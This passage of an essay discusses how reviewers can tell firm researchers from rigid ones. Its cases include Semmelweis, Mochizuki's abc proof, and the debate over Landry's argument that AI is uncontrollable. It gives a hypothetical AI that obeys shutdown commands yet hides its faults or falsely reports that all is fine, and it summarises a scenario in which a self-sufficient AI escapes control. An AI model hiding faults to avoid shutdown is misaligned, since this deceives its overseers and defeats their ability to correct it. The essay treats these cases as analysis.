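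Critics also objected to Semmelweis's theory. From 1850 he claimed that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, argues that this was false as doctors then understood the disease, because they identified it by symptoms and post-mortem findings that covered several disorders. The claim could be true only if Semmelweis defined the disease by its cause. Defining diseases by their causes later became essential to research on infection, although doing so here can look like a way to exclude counterexamples. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant, listed 30 possible causes and accepted that matter from corpses explained some cases. Most obstetricians similarly agreed that chlorine washing was useful but did not accept that the disease had only one cause.

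Semmelweis did try to answer the objection about natural variation. In 1849 he put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and in seven of them he found much the same damage as in the women who had died. A further series in 1850 gave unclear results. But he didn't publish the experiments at the time. Apart from a lecture in 1850 and some papers from 1857 onwards, he largely didn't answer his critics for 13 years. He later explained that he disliked polemics and had trusted that he would be proved right in time.

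Semmelweis suffered more from this silence than Perelman did from his. His friends spread the news for him, but the modern article *Ignaz Semmelweis: a victim of harassment?* faults them for not mentioning that infection could come from living patients as well as corpses. That made the theory easier for critics to dismiss. The omission can't fully explain why they dismissed it, because Kadar and Croft found that a visiting obstetrician, Friedrich Wieger, had published an accurate account in 1849, and the Paris editors rejected that account. But the misunderstanding lasted. *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909) records that in 1861 Eduard von Siebold, a professor at Göttingen, was still writing that Semmelweis thought corpses were the chief or only cause.

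By then Semmelweis had begun to attack his critics. In his 1860 book he called Braun's account "a horrible example of the monstrosities that occur when one compiles without understanding", and declined to discuss it in detail. In doing so he dismissed Braun's suggestion that microscopic parasites might cause childbed fever. Microbes do cause it, so Braun was closer to the truth than Semmelweis on that point, although he was wrong to think that they usually travelled through the air.

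The open letters followed in 1861 and 1862. Semmelweis calculated that at least 1,924 women had died avoidably in the Vienna hospital over ten years, and accused Joseph Späth, a professor in the city, of taking part in a massacre. He told F. W. Scanzoni of Würzburg that if Scanzoni kept teaching that the disease was epidemic, without first answering Semmelweis's theory, "I denounce you before God and the world as a murderer". In another letter he warned Scanzoni to accept the theory if he wanted to save his reputation. He also sent an open letter to Siebold, an old friend whose criticism Sinclair describes as "not unfriendly". The last letter, addressed to all professors of midwifery, was 92 pages long and ended with a promise of more.

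The letters contain arguments as well as insults, and a reader who stopped at the word "murderer" would have missed a good one. One defence of the Würzburg hospital was that doctors couldn't have caused its outbreak, because students hadn't examined the women. Semmelweis replied that Scanzoni, his assistant or the midwives could have carried infection from the gynaecology patients in the same building.

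Even Semmelweis's admirers don't claim that the letters persuaded many people. Sinclair quotes another biographer, Bruck, who thought they only embittered the dispute and won Semmelweis no new friends. Bruck believed that Semmelweis should have built the professors a "golden bridge", a way to change their minds without humiliation. Sinclair doubted that this would have worked, because the professors hadn't studied the book. Zoltán (1970), in *Semmelweis*, defends the letters as the response of a man who knew that thousands were dying needlessly, but concedes that they didn't make the theory easier to accept. Zoltán does credit them with shocking the profession so much that it could no longer dismiss the question.

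The recipients reacted in different ways. Siebold didn't reply, but made a sarcastic remark in print. Späth had accepted Semmelweis's view by 1864, but Carter attributes this mainly to Späth's own studies of the hospital's statistics, which repeated much of Semmelweis's evidence. Scanzoni called the disease infectious in his 1867 textbook, but still blamed bad air for most cases and, according to Sinclair, maintained that he had been right about the disease all along.

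The quarrel may also have kept some people from giving Semmelweis credit. Carl Mayrhofer, who worked under Braun, had concluded by 1865 that a single cause explained every case and that doctors' hands usually spread it, but he never mentioned Semmelweis. Carter suggests that Mayrhofer kept quiet because Braun controlled his career and hated Semmelweis. The evidence is circumstantial. Braun had also opposed Semmelweis long before the open letters, so the letters can't be the only cause.

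### Being right and being hard to work with

Smith and Semmelweis both attacked named critics in public, but Semmelweis was right about his main point and Smith was wrong. Anyone could have found this out by ignoring the insults and checking the polygon and the death rates. The two cases were chosen for their contrast, so they don't show how often people who escalate are right. Semmelweis has had many biographers because hand disinfection works, while most people who wrote furious letters about a mistaken theory have had none. His case also fits the invented figures used earlier, in which a few of the sound proposals came from people who escalated.

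How far someone escalates may depend more on what they think is at stake than on whether they are right. Semmelweis told Siebold that the groans of dying women drowned out the voice of his heart. An alignment researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may also feel that being polite will let people die, and will feel this just as strongly if the theory is wrong. Illness may also be a cause, though a reviewer can't diagnose it from an abusive e-mail. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865, and some writers have seen his letters as an early symptom. Zoltán disagrees, because Semmelweis continued to work successfully after writing them.

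Escalation is better evidence of how much trouble an applicant will be to work with. If a public dispute takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it adds $4,000, or 10%, to the cost of a $40,000 grant. The funder may also lose a reviewer who doesn't want to go through it again. One angry complaint after a careless rejection is weak evidence, but an applicant who has attacked several critics, including friendly ones like Siebold, will probably do it again.

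People can sometimes use an idea without dealing with its author, as many obstetricians did when they adopted chlorine washing without accepting Semmelweis's theory. But a funder has to deal with the applicant if the proof hasn't been written yet. An applicant who treats every objection as an attack will probably miss some useful ones, as Semmelweis did when he dismissed Braun's suggestion about parasites.

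## Telling a confident rebuttal from rigidity

An applicant is *firm* if she keeps her claim because the objections so far don't defeat it, and she can say what would. She is *rigid* if no objection, however good, would change her mind. Either applicant may write "I'm still sure the theorem holds", so that sentence doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

An applicant's *confidence* is how probable she thinks her claim is, while firmness and rigidity are about how much that probability changes when she meets a good objection. Suppose a firm applicant is 99% sure of her theorem and hears an objection that is ten times as probable if the theorem is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, her odds fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, or about 91%. She will still say the theorem holds, as a rigid applicant would. A second, independent objection of the same strength should lower her confidence to about 50%,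 and only then would the reviewer notice a difference. Edward Nelson was still defending his proof after Tao's first explanation and withdrew it after the fourth.

Someone can be modest about a theory and still be rigid. A person who gives her theory a 30% chance, and still gives it 30% after three strong objections, is as rigid as someone who stays at 99%.

### What philosophers mean by closed-mindedness

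In *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), Robert Roberts and Jay Wood treat firmness as a virtue between holding beliefs too loosely and too tightly. A researcher who dropped every idea at the first difficulty would never find out what any of them could do. How tightly to hold a belief depends on how well supported it is, so a reviewer can't expect the same firmness from every applicant.

Heather Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and dogmatism as the kind of closed-mindedness that protects a belief someone already holds. Inability matters for outsider proposals because an applicant may sincerely want to understand an objection but have built a vocabulary in which she can't express it. Her replies will look much like those of someone who refuses to listen. The definition is limited to relevant options because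 nobody has to engage seriously with every objection.

Quassim Cassam, in *Vices of the Mind* (2019), calls closed-mindedness a stealthy vice, meaning that people who have it tend not to notice it. If he is right, a reviewer will learn little by asking applicants whether they are open to criticism. Cassam also thinks that people who know something should generally be prepared to rebut challenges to it, and that they may lose their right to be confident if they only dismiss those challenges.

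Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1973 that new evidence can take knowledge away. A rigid author overlooks this and follows the reasoning Harman was replying to, an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke that seems to justify dismissing criticism. On Kripke's argument, if the corrigibility applicant knows that her theorem is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and she should avoid being misled, so she may decide now to disregard every future objection. But if a logician shows her a plausible counterexample tomorrow, she may no longer know that the theorem holds, and then she is not justified in disregarding the counterexample.

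### Checklists for spotting cranks

People who receive many strange theories have tried to recognise their authors by outward signs. Martin Gardner, a science writer, described the typical crank in a 1952 book, later reissued as *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*. The chemist Irving Langmuir listed six symptoms of what he called pathological science in a 1953 lecture. Fred Gruenberger, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, published a scored test in *Science* in 1964, with up to 100 points for work that looked scientific. The Crackpot Index by John Baez, who hosted the discussion of Nelson's proof, instead adds points for bad signs. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong, for readers with ten minutes to decide whether to keep reading.

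The table sorts typical items by what they are about. Some could go in more than one column.

| List | Handling of criticism | Content of the theory | Manners or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Thinks colleagues are blockheads; feels persecuted | Attacks the best-established theories | Works in isolation; thinks himself a genius; coins jargon |
| Langmuir | Meets criticism with excuses made up on the spot | Effects close to the limit of detection; claims of great accuracy; fantastic theories | Supporters rise to about half, then dwindle |
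| Gruenberger | 15 points, including open-mindedness and absence of paranoia | 57 points, including public verification, prediction and controlled experiments | 28 points, including humility, clear communication and backing from authorities |
| Baez | Keeps a false statement after careful correction; compares critics to Nazis | Makes no testable predictions | Writes in capitals; suggests he deserves a Nobel Prize |
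| Aaronson | None directly | Conflicts with a known impossibility result and doesn't mention it; has no new idea | Doesn't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics |

Few items on most lists concern how someone handles criticism, and several of those are really about tone. Aaronson's list has no item about replies because it is meant for use before anyone has objected, but his sign about impossibility results is close to one. A known impossibility result is an objection published before the author started, so a reviewer can see how the author dealt with it without contacting the author.

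Apparently no one has published a test of any of these lists. Such a test would require people to score a sample of theories without knowing how they turned out, and then a comparison of the scores with the outcomes. The lists mostly come from memorable bad cases, so at best a reviewer can learn from them how common a trait is among people with unsound theories. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the reviewer would also need to know how common the trait is among outsiders who were right. Semmelweis felt persecuted and attacked his colleagues, and Nelson attacked one of the best-established theories there is. Langmuir's symptoms have a similar problem, because the detectors that first recorded gravitational waves were also measuring an effect close to the limit of detection.

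Langmuir's item about excuses comes closest to a test of rigidity, but it can mislead, and his own example shows that a person can make bad excuses without being rigid. Around 1930 he visited a laboratory at Columbia University where Arthur Barnes was counting faint flashes on a screen. Barnes and his colleague Bergen Davis believed that the counts changed sharply at particular voltages. Langmuir secretly had the voltage switched on and off, and found that the counts didn't follow it. When he told Barnes, Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube and plates that had warped with the temperature. Langmuir thought the speed of this answer was damning. Yet in 1931 Davis and Barnes published a note admitting that suggestion might have influenced their counts.

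### Signs in the content of a reply

A reviewer can look instead at how the applicant answers the objection. Five signs seem useful, though nobody has validated these either. The first three make up the reasoned defence described earlier.

1. **She can restate the objection so that the critic accepts the restatement.** Nelson managed this only in his retraction.
2. **She names the premise she disputes.** Nelson did this even while he was wrong.
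3. **She says what would refute her.** James Smith couldn't have, because his argument for his value of pi was circular.
4. **She concedes small errors.** This is weak evidence if the error is a misprint. It is better evidence if the concession costs her something, such as a lemma she was proud of.
5. **She doesn't need a new excuse for each objection.** Different objections may deserve different answers, so the reviewer should check whether the answers are consistent with each other and whether any of them commits her to something further, as Lakatos required of a repair.

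Suppose a reviewer tells the corrigibility applicant that a system could obey every shutdown command and still avoid shutdown by hiding the faults that would make its operators want to give the command.

A firm reply might read: "You're saying that obedience isn't enough, because the system controls what its operators know when they decide. I agree that this would defeat the purpose. But clause (b) of Definition 3 requires the system to send the same reports whether or not the off switch works, so a system that hid faults to avoid shutdown would violate it. I was wrong to write in the introduction that only commands matter, and I'll correct it. If you can describe a system that satisfies clause (b) and still misleads its operators, the theorem fails."

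A rigid reply might read: "Your objection applies only to behavioural corrigibility. My framework works at a deeper, structural level, where a corrigible system would never hide a fault. Readers who have worked through all 80 pages don't see this as a problem."

Both replies are confident, and the rigid one is more polite than many sound researchers' replies. But the applicant who wrote it never says what the structural level is. The applicant also assumes that a system meeting the definition wouldn't hide faults, which is what the reviewer had questioned, and implies that anyone who still disagrees hasn't read enough.

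The difference becomes clearer if the reviewer writes back. He describes a system that reports that everything is fine whether or not the off switch works. This system satisfies clause (b) and misleads its operators, so it is the counterexample the firm applicant asked for. She now has to withdraw the theorem or add a condition about honesty. The rigid applicant can send her first answer again, because it would fit any objection.

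### How a skilled rigid author could pass

Someone determined to keep her theorem could still have written the firm reply. She could restate the objection perfectly, correct her introduction and promise to withdraw if the reviewer found a counterexample. When he described the system that always reports that everything is fine, she could answer that a message that never changes carries no information, so it isn't a "report" under Definition 3. This sounds reasonable, and it might have been what she meant all along. If she answers every later counterexample with a similar clarification, her offer to withdraw meant nothing, but the reviewer would need several rounds to find out.

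He can make this harder by asking her to define "report" before he looks for a counterexample, and by agreeing with her on a third person to decide whether he has found one, though this takes time.

A confident applicant can seem rigid if she has good reasons that she can't yet put into words, or if the critic rejects every restatement of his objection because he doesn't want to lose the argument. In the second case, the reviewer needs someone other than the critic to judge whether the restatement is fair.

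### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

These signs are hardest to read when both sides are experts and each accuses the other of missing the point. Shinichi Mochizuki is an established mathematician who, according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*, entered Princeton at 16 and became a full professor at Kyoto University at 32. In 2012 he posted four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and claimed that it proved the abc conjecture, one of the most famous open problems about whole numbers.

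The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Multiplying the different primes that divide a, b or c, each used once, gives a number r. Usually c is smaller than r, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have c larger than r raised to that power.

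Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, outlines his strategy with a simplified example. He takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and joins them by a map that raises each number to the Nth power. The map respects multiplication, because (xy)^N = x^N·y^N, but not addition. It also multiplies a number's *height*, roughly the logarithm of its size, by N. Mochizuki claims that, using only what the two copies share, he can compare the heights on both sides and show that multiplying by N makes almost no difference. If Nh is at most h + e, where h is the height and e is a small error, then h is at most e/(N − 1), so the height can't be large. In the full theory, a bound of this kind yields the abc conjecture.

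Nearly everything depends on whether the comparison is legitimate. Mochizuki makes it in his third paper, in Corollary 3.12, which he derives from Theorem 3.11.

In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, travelled to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (Woit, 2018), a post on a mathematical physicist's blog that has followed the dispute for years, links to the write-ups that both sides then released. Scholze and Stix argued that the separate copies made no difference to the argument and could be treated as one. Once they are, the comparison passes around a loop of number lines whose scales don't match, and the correction needed is so large that the final inequality can't prove the conjecture.

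According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), Mochizuki answered that the supposed gap in his proof came from Scholze and Stix's simplifications. Woit, who claims no expertise in the subject, thought Mochizuki hadn't effectively addressed the objection. In April 2020 a journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, but the other editors said he had recused himself. According to Woit's *Latest on abc* (2020), Scholze said his judgement hadn't changed, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof, told Nature that community opinion hadn't moved much either.

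### How Mochizuki does on the five signs

Mochizuki names the premise he disputes, which is that the copies can be treated as one. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls the people who accept it the "redundant copies school". He has also conceded errors. When two mathematicians found a mistake in his fourth paper in 2012, he acknowledged it and posted a correction.

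His restatement of the objection is harder to judge. He agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop doesn't match up, and says this happens whenever someone works within a single copy of arithmetic, so he understood their calculation. But they don't accept that his argument avoids the mismatch, and his manner has not made agreement easier, since his replies escalate the dispute while defending the mathematics. Woit, in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021), points out that the 2021 reply never names Scholze and Stix, and thought its non-technical sections badly damaged Mochizuki's credibility. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, Mochizuki (2025) gives one section the heading "Disregard for fundamental democratic principles" and devotes another, much longer one to what he sees as his critics' mathematical misunderstandings.

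For eight years he has given critics essentially the same explanation, that they haven't understood the theory, rather than inventing a new excuse for each one. This passes the fifth sign as worded, but a single explanation that covers every possible critic is no better than a new one each time. The explanation might also be true, since a theory that really was this unfamiliar would produce many honest misunderstandings.

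It is least clear what would refute him. In 2026 he welcomed *Lean*, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. But he regards it mainly as a way to communicate the logic of IUT, which he calls "rather simple", and not as a test that IUT might fail. By April his group had some code for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12, but he described the code as skeletal and not yet ready for the public. Such code can run without errors if the author enters a disputed step as an assumption, so other mathematicians need to see what he assumed.

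### The position in 2026

In March 2026 ZEN University in Japan announced Project LANA, an independent attempt to check Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The project, led by Fumiharu Kato, aims to formalise the surrounding field in Lean and then verify IUT. *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members. They include Kedlaya and Yuichiro Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute, so neither doubters nor supporters can easily dismiss the group.

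On 17 July 2026, after almost two years of full-scale work, the project released an interim report. Many of the project's members couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, Mochizuki's papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of the same volume must agree. The project hasn't decided whether the gap is in the proof or in its members' understanding. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says the project is still suspending judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture.

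The report also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about whether Mochizuki's strategy relies on the loop they criticized. In passages a reader quoted under Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), LANA's members accept that the loop doesn't match up and that repairing it would ruin the result. But they understand Mochizuki's strategy to need a different compatibility condition instead, which they call "not manifestly false" but can't prove. Woit replied that this changes nothing, since Scholze and Stix had pointed to the right place and nobody has filled the gap there. He doesn't find it remotely plausible that Mochizuki has a proof that everyone else has failed to understand.

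Woit seems right that there is no accepted proof, and Mochizuki should have to supply the missing step. But the critics may also have claimed too much. A comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes Scholze as writing in 2020 that nothing like Mochizuki's approach could work, and LANA's analysis doesn't support a claim that strong. Joshi (2025) also faults both sides in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, calling Mochizuki's proof incomplete and arguing that Scholze and Stix drew too broad a conclusion. Joshi is defending a rival theory that neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts.

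Scholze put his own work to a harder test in 2020, when he challenged Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his. They finished in July 2022 (ZEN Mathematics Center, *For the LANA Project Announcement*, 2026). Two leaders of that effort, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, are now core members of LANA. Scholze's theorem was easier to check because he could explain every step to the people writing the code.

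Writing such code is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. But mathematicians already understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas nobody outside Mochizuki's circle can state the argument missing from his proof. People also have to check that the code proves what the paper claims. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

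Eight years of replies haven't settled whether Mochizuki is firm or rigid. LANA made progress by setting that question aside and writing down the exact condition his argument needs. A reviewer can likewise ask the corrigibility applicant to state the disputed step on one page, with every term defined, so that a logician who has never met her can look for a flaw in it.

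## A disputed case: the uncontrollability argument and AI Safety Camp

Forrest Landry, a philosopher from outside the AI safety field, argues that nobody can keep a self-sufficient AI safe in the long run, however well its designers do their work. An AI is *self-sufficient* if it can maintain, replace and extend its own machinery without human workers. Remmelt Ellen has spent years explaining this argument to alignment researchers, mostly without convincing them. He also helps run AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that puts newcomers into small research teams. The camp often lacks money, and at least one potential donor has said he didn't give mainly because of the way Ellen argues.

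### The argument in its clearest form

Will Petillo wrote the clearest short version, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with Ellen's help in editing. Its nine steps come to this:

1. No system can sense, model and control everything its actions affect, so even a superintelligent AI will cause some things it didn't foresee.
2. The AI keeps changing as it learns, repairs itself and adds hardware. Some changes will happen to make a part of it better at lasting, growing or copying itself.
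3. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that only serve the AI's original goals.
4. Holding back this pressure indefinitely takes more control than any system can have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions (making silicon chips takes temperatures and chemicals that kill people), and machines have the competitive advantage.
6. The AI therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

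Alignment researchers usually worry that designers will give an AI the wrong goals. Petillo grants that designers might get the goals right but asks whether those goals would last. He compares the danger to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that begin to grow out of control, but a single cell that escapes can kill the body.

Ellen and several readers agreed that the argument depends mainly on step 4, the claim about control. Instead of trying to prove it, Petillo asked whether the world is more like a gas or like three bodies orbiting each other. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny error in the starting positions grows until predictions of their paths are useless.

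But people can often control what they can't predict, provided they correct errors fast enough. Suppose harmful changes inside an AI would double every month if unchecked. If the AI removes 60% of them each month, it is left with 80% as many as the month before, and they die out. If it removes only 40%, it is left with 120% as many, and after 30 months there are over 200 times as many as at the start. Landry has to show that no AI could correct fast enough, which doesn't follow from an AI's inability to foresee everything.

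A commenter under Petillo's post made the similar objection that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and not pushing the equipment to its limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. Ellen replied that backups work well in aircraft, where the code stays the same, but may not work in a system that keeps rewriting its code and rebuilding its hardware. Another defender of the argument pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That is a good example of control failing where nobody thought to look, but it doesn't show that failures must accumulate until everyone is dead.

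Landry has a better answer, based on selection. The AI removes the harmful changes it detects, so the changes that survive will tend to be ones it doesn't detect. If one kind of harmful change escapes detection completely, removing 60% of the others won't stop it. A proof would have to show that such changes must arise and must become lethal before the AI notices the damage and responds.

Another commenter asked why an AI that cared about people and understood all this wouldn't shut itself down first. A defender objected that the question assumed an aligned AI. Petillo then confirmed that his version assumes alignment at the start, so the question was fair.

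### Christiano's comment and the replies

In the winter of 2022–23, Ellen linked on LessWrong to Landry's account of their three-hour call. He asked readers to be patient, and said he had tried seven summaries and that a short, precise and intuitive one wasn't going to work.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, responded after what he called a light reading. In a linked essay, Landry had likened his method to Galois theory, which shows why no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations. Christiano said he was very interested in an impossibility argument like that, but he couldn't find one in the essay. Landry claimed complete certainty, called an informal argument a proof, used a technical term that Christiano couldn't find defined anywhere, and alluded to limits on prediction without explaining them. As a counterexample,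 Christiano argued that nobody can predict all the long-term effects of having a child, yet people can have children responsibly, so unpredictability alone can't be what makes an AI unsafe. He thought the whole scientific community would probably consider the writing "crankery". He allowed that this might be the scientists' blind spot, and suggested clearer explanations as the next step.

Ellen posted Landry's response in the comments. Much of it concerned Christiano's bracketed remark that it would be an exaggeration to claim complete certainty even that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Landry argued that conservation of energy rules such machines out, that conservation rests on symmetry, and that logic rests on symmetry too, so Christiano was rejecting logic. One step in this argument, that every valid inference also works in reverse, is wrong. A number divisible by 4 must be even,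 but an even number need not be divisible by 4. Landry also said that Christiano had himself engaged in crankery. He wrote that he had claimed complete certainty on purpose, to identify readers who prefer social signalling to rigorous reasoning, which let him treat any objection to the claim as a sign that the reader was one of them.

Ellen answered the comparison with children by saying that a child needs the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else, while an AI's hardware doesn't. He then complained of a double standard, saying that readers had accepted Christiano's earlier statement that it *felt* as if it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment, but wanted a rigorous proof from Landry. Another commenter had already called Christiano's criticism an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard applied to only one side. Ellen added that the burden of proof should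 fall on people who want to build dangerous machinery.

He is right about the burden of proof, since anyone planning to build a superintelligence ought to have more than a feeling that it will be safe. But Christiano acknowledged that his view was a feeling, whereas Landry claimed to be certain, so it was fair to ask Landry for more justification. And the lack of a proof that people can control such an AI doesn't show that control is impossible.

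Ellen and Landry both brought up Kurt Gödel, who proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question about whole numbers. Ellen suggested that if Gödel had published only an outline and a startling conclusion, a leading researcher might have dismissed him as a crank too. That may be right, but Gödel published the proof. He announced his result at a conference in September 1930, and within three months John von Neumann had understood it well enough to derive a further theorem. Christiano was asking to see a proof, not rejecting an unfamiliar one, and he asked again after conceding that certainty about perpetual motion would be "a forgivable exaggeration".

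### What later readers made of it

A reader of Petillo's post also asked for a link to the proof of the claim about control. Ellen warned that his answer would sound unsatisfying. He said the reasoning used an unfamiliar analytical language, and that explaining it rarely worked unless the listener spent at least a fifth as much time on it as he did. He gave no link, but he listed what someone would need to examine, including which changes selection can act on and which of those a control system can detect and correct.

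Another critic had tried to read a 134-page version of Landry's book on metaphysics and could make no sense of it. The critic then addressed the argument itself, pointing out that people and automated systems in semiconductor factories notice and correct failures before they build up and kill everyone there. Ellen replied that these factories depend on living workers and an economy of living people, so they can't keep running if they become too deadly. A self-sufficient AI wouldn't have that constraint. This is probably his best reply because he identifies a safeguard that would disappear, although he doesn't establish whether the AI's own controls would be enough without it.

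Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, raised the matter again in January 2024 while discussing the camp's funding. Ellen asked him to judge whether the reply to Christiano was relevant, soundly based and consistent. Kwa answered that he had no idea because he didn't understand it. He said it read vaguely like a summary of crankery. He hadn't read more of Landry's work because he thought the chance that it was crankery was over 90%. Kwa didn't claim to have found a mistake, and his estimate rested largely on how the writing looked and on what others had said, so a donor shouldn't treat it as a second expert verdict alongside Christiano's.

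Ellen answered that even a 5% chance of the argument being right might justify a closer look, given the stakes. But advocates of many other theories could claim the same 5%, and Ellen himself needed months to work through this one.

People who did spend longer on the argument came to different conclusions. Petillo took no position on whether it is true, but reported that its main claim wasn't what he had first thought and that he became less sceptical as he understood it better. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher who attended the camp in 2022, argued about it with Ellen in comments on a shared document. He said Ellen engaged energetically and in good faith. But Bushnaq found Landry's arguments unconvincing, neither he nor another researcher, Quintin Pope, could get Ellen to see why, and eventually it felt pointless to continue. Ellen remembers taking Bushnaq's counterarguments seriously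 and investigating them further after Bushnaq had stopped. Both accounts may be accurate. A donor who read only these two summaries couldn't tell whether Ellen kept his view because the counterarguments were weak or because nothing would have changed his mind.

The table classifies individual replies from these exchanges. A different observer could reasonably classify most of them another way.

| Reply | Classification | Why someone might disagree |
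|---|---|---|
| Landry on perpetual motion | Ignoring, because Christiano's main complaint was the missing argument | Landry did answer the sentence he quoted, and Christiano later softened it |
| Landry on Christiano's own "crankery" | Escalating | Christiano had used the word first, though about the writing |
| Ellen on having a child | Defending | The difference he names doesn't show that control must fail |
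| Ellen on double standards | Defending, with some escalation where he calls Christiano a gatekeeper | A complaint about unequal standards can be true, and then a reviewer should hear it |
| Ellen on the request for a link | Ignoring, since he supplied no proof | He explained why and described what a proof would involve |
| Ellen on semiconductor factories | Defending | Few would, whatever they think of the conclusion |

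Ellen also made concessions. He told the critic who objected to the word "proof" that such reactions had led him and Landry to write "formal reasoning" instead. In 2024 he said he shouldn't have shared some of the early posts, because they were unpolished and guided readers poorly through the reasoning. He thought he should have waited until he had one explanation that people around him didn't find extremely unintuitive. He wrote that an unknown author with counterintuitive reasoning and an unwelcome conclusion can fail in many ways.

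Ellen gave something up in making these concessions, but they concern how he presented the argument. Dropping the word "proof" comes closest to changing his view, because he now claims less for his reasoning. He still maintained that people can't control such an AI well enough to stay safe.

### What the funders said

Funding the camp is a separate question, because its donors mostly pay for other people's projects. In January 2024 its organisers asked for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, saying that their personal savings were running out and they needed at least $28,000.

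Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in the comments why he had recommended against funding what he thought was the 2023 edition. He was excited about only a small fraction of the research leads, who propose and run each team's project, and thought the leads were much weaker than in earlier years. He still felt good about the fund's past grants to the camp. He said nothing about Ellen's replies to criticism. Ellen had been telling donors about an earlier message in which Habryka also expressed little interest in the camp's projects on not building uncontrollable AI, so the subject matter may have influenced his recommendation.

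Habryka gave another reason a year later, in the winter of 2024–25, when the camp was raising money for its 11th edition. This time he was explaining why he wasn't supporting it himself. He wrote that he would have considered filling the funding gap if not for the change he saw in Ellen. He thought campaigning to stop AI was reasonable, but he complained that Ellen kept making arguments he found incomprehensible, reacted badly when people tried to explain what was wrong with them, and made false statements with great confidence.

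The two explanations are compatible because they concern different money at different times. Only the later one includes Ellen's handling of criticism as a reason not to fund the camp, so that reason should not be attributed to the fund's earlier decision.

Ellen asked Habryka for specifics. Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback on the substance, and that if this wasn't enough, nobody could ever be judged. He has a point, because a funder can't keep arguing until the other person accepts a negative verdict. But a donor reading the thread had no way to check the verdict. A single example of an objection and Ellen's response would have helped.

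Open Philanthropy had also declined to fund the camp. A former participant guessed publicly that Ellen's political stances had made him too risky to support. The head of the team that evaluated the camp replied that the leadership's involvement in protests against AI was not a factor, but didn't say what was.

Kwa connected Ellen's arguments to the camp more directly. In an edit to his comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he said he didn't mean to attack Ellen's character and acknowledged that Ellen might have contributed substantially to the camp's past success, but he worried that Ellen couldn't distinguish crankery from good research. This worry matters less because Ellen didn't choose all the projects. His co-organiser, Linda Linsefors, oversaw most of them in 2024, and a year later she said that Ellen hadn't yet accepted any she would have rejected. She wasn't a neutral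 witness, but a donor could have checked her claim by reading the project list.

Habryka also worried about the camp's reputation. He had heard several people say they were hesitant to take part because of Ellen. If such hesitation was common, the camp would lose good applicants no matter how sound its projects were.

### The camp's record and later history

Bushnaq defended the camp even though he rejected Landry's argument and thought Ellen was wrong in a way that resembled a crank's. He pointed out that the programme had been excellent during his own edition, when Ellen was already posting similar material. He doubted that he would have become a safety researcher without it, and he had given it €5,000. He had argued with Ellen at length, but he gave Landry's argument little weight in judging the camp because he had seen the camp work.

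Other evidence points the same way, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the camp. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an earlier assessment by someone who had talked to participants, called them consistently impressive. Arb Research, a consultancy that the camp paid to assess it, estimated provisionally that the camp produced one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Kwa objected that the assessment wasn't independent and that the number of new researchers is weak evidence of the value of their work. He also noted that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. The organisers replied that they aimed to train newcomers, not to publish papers.

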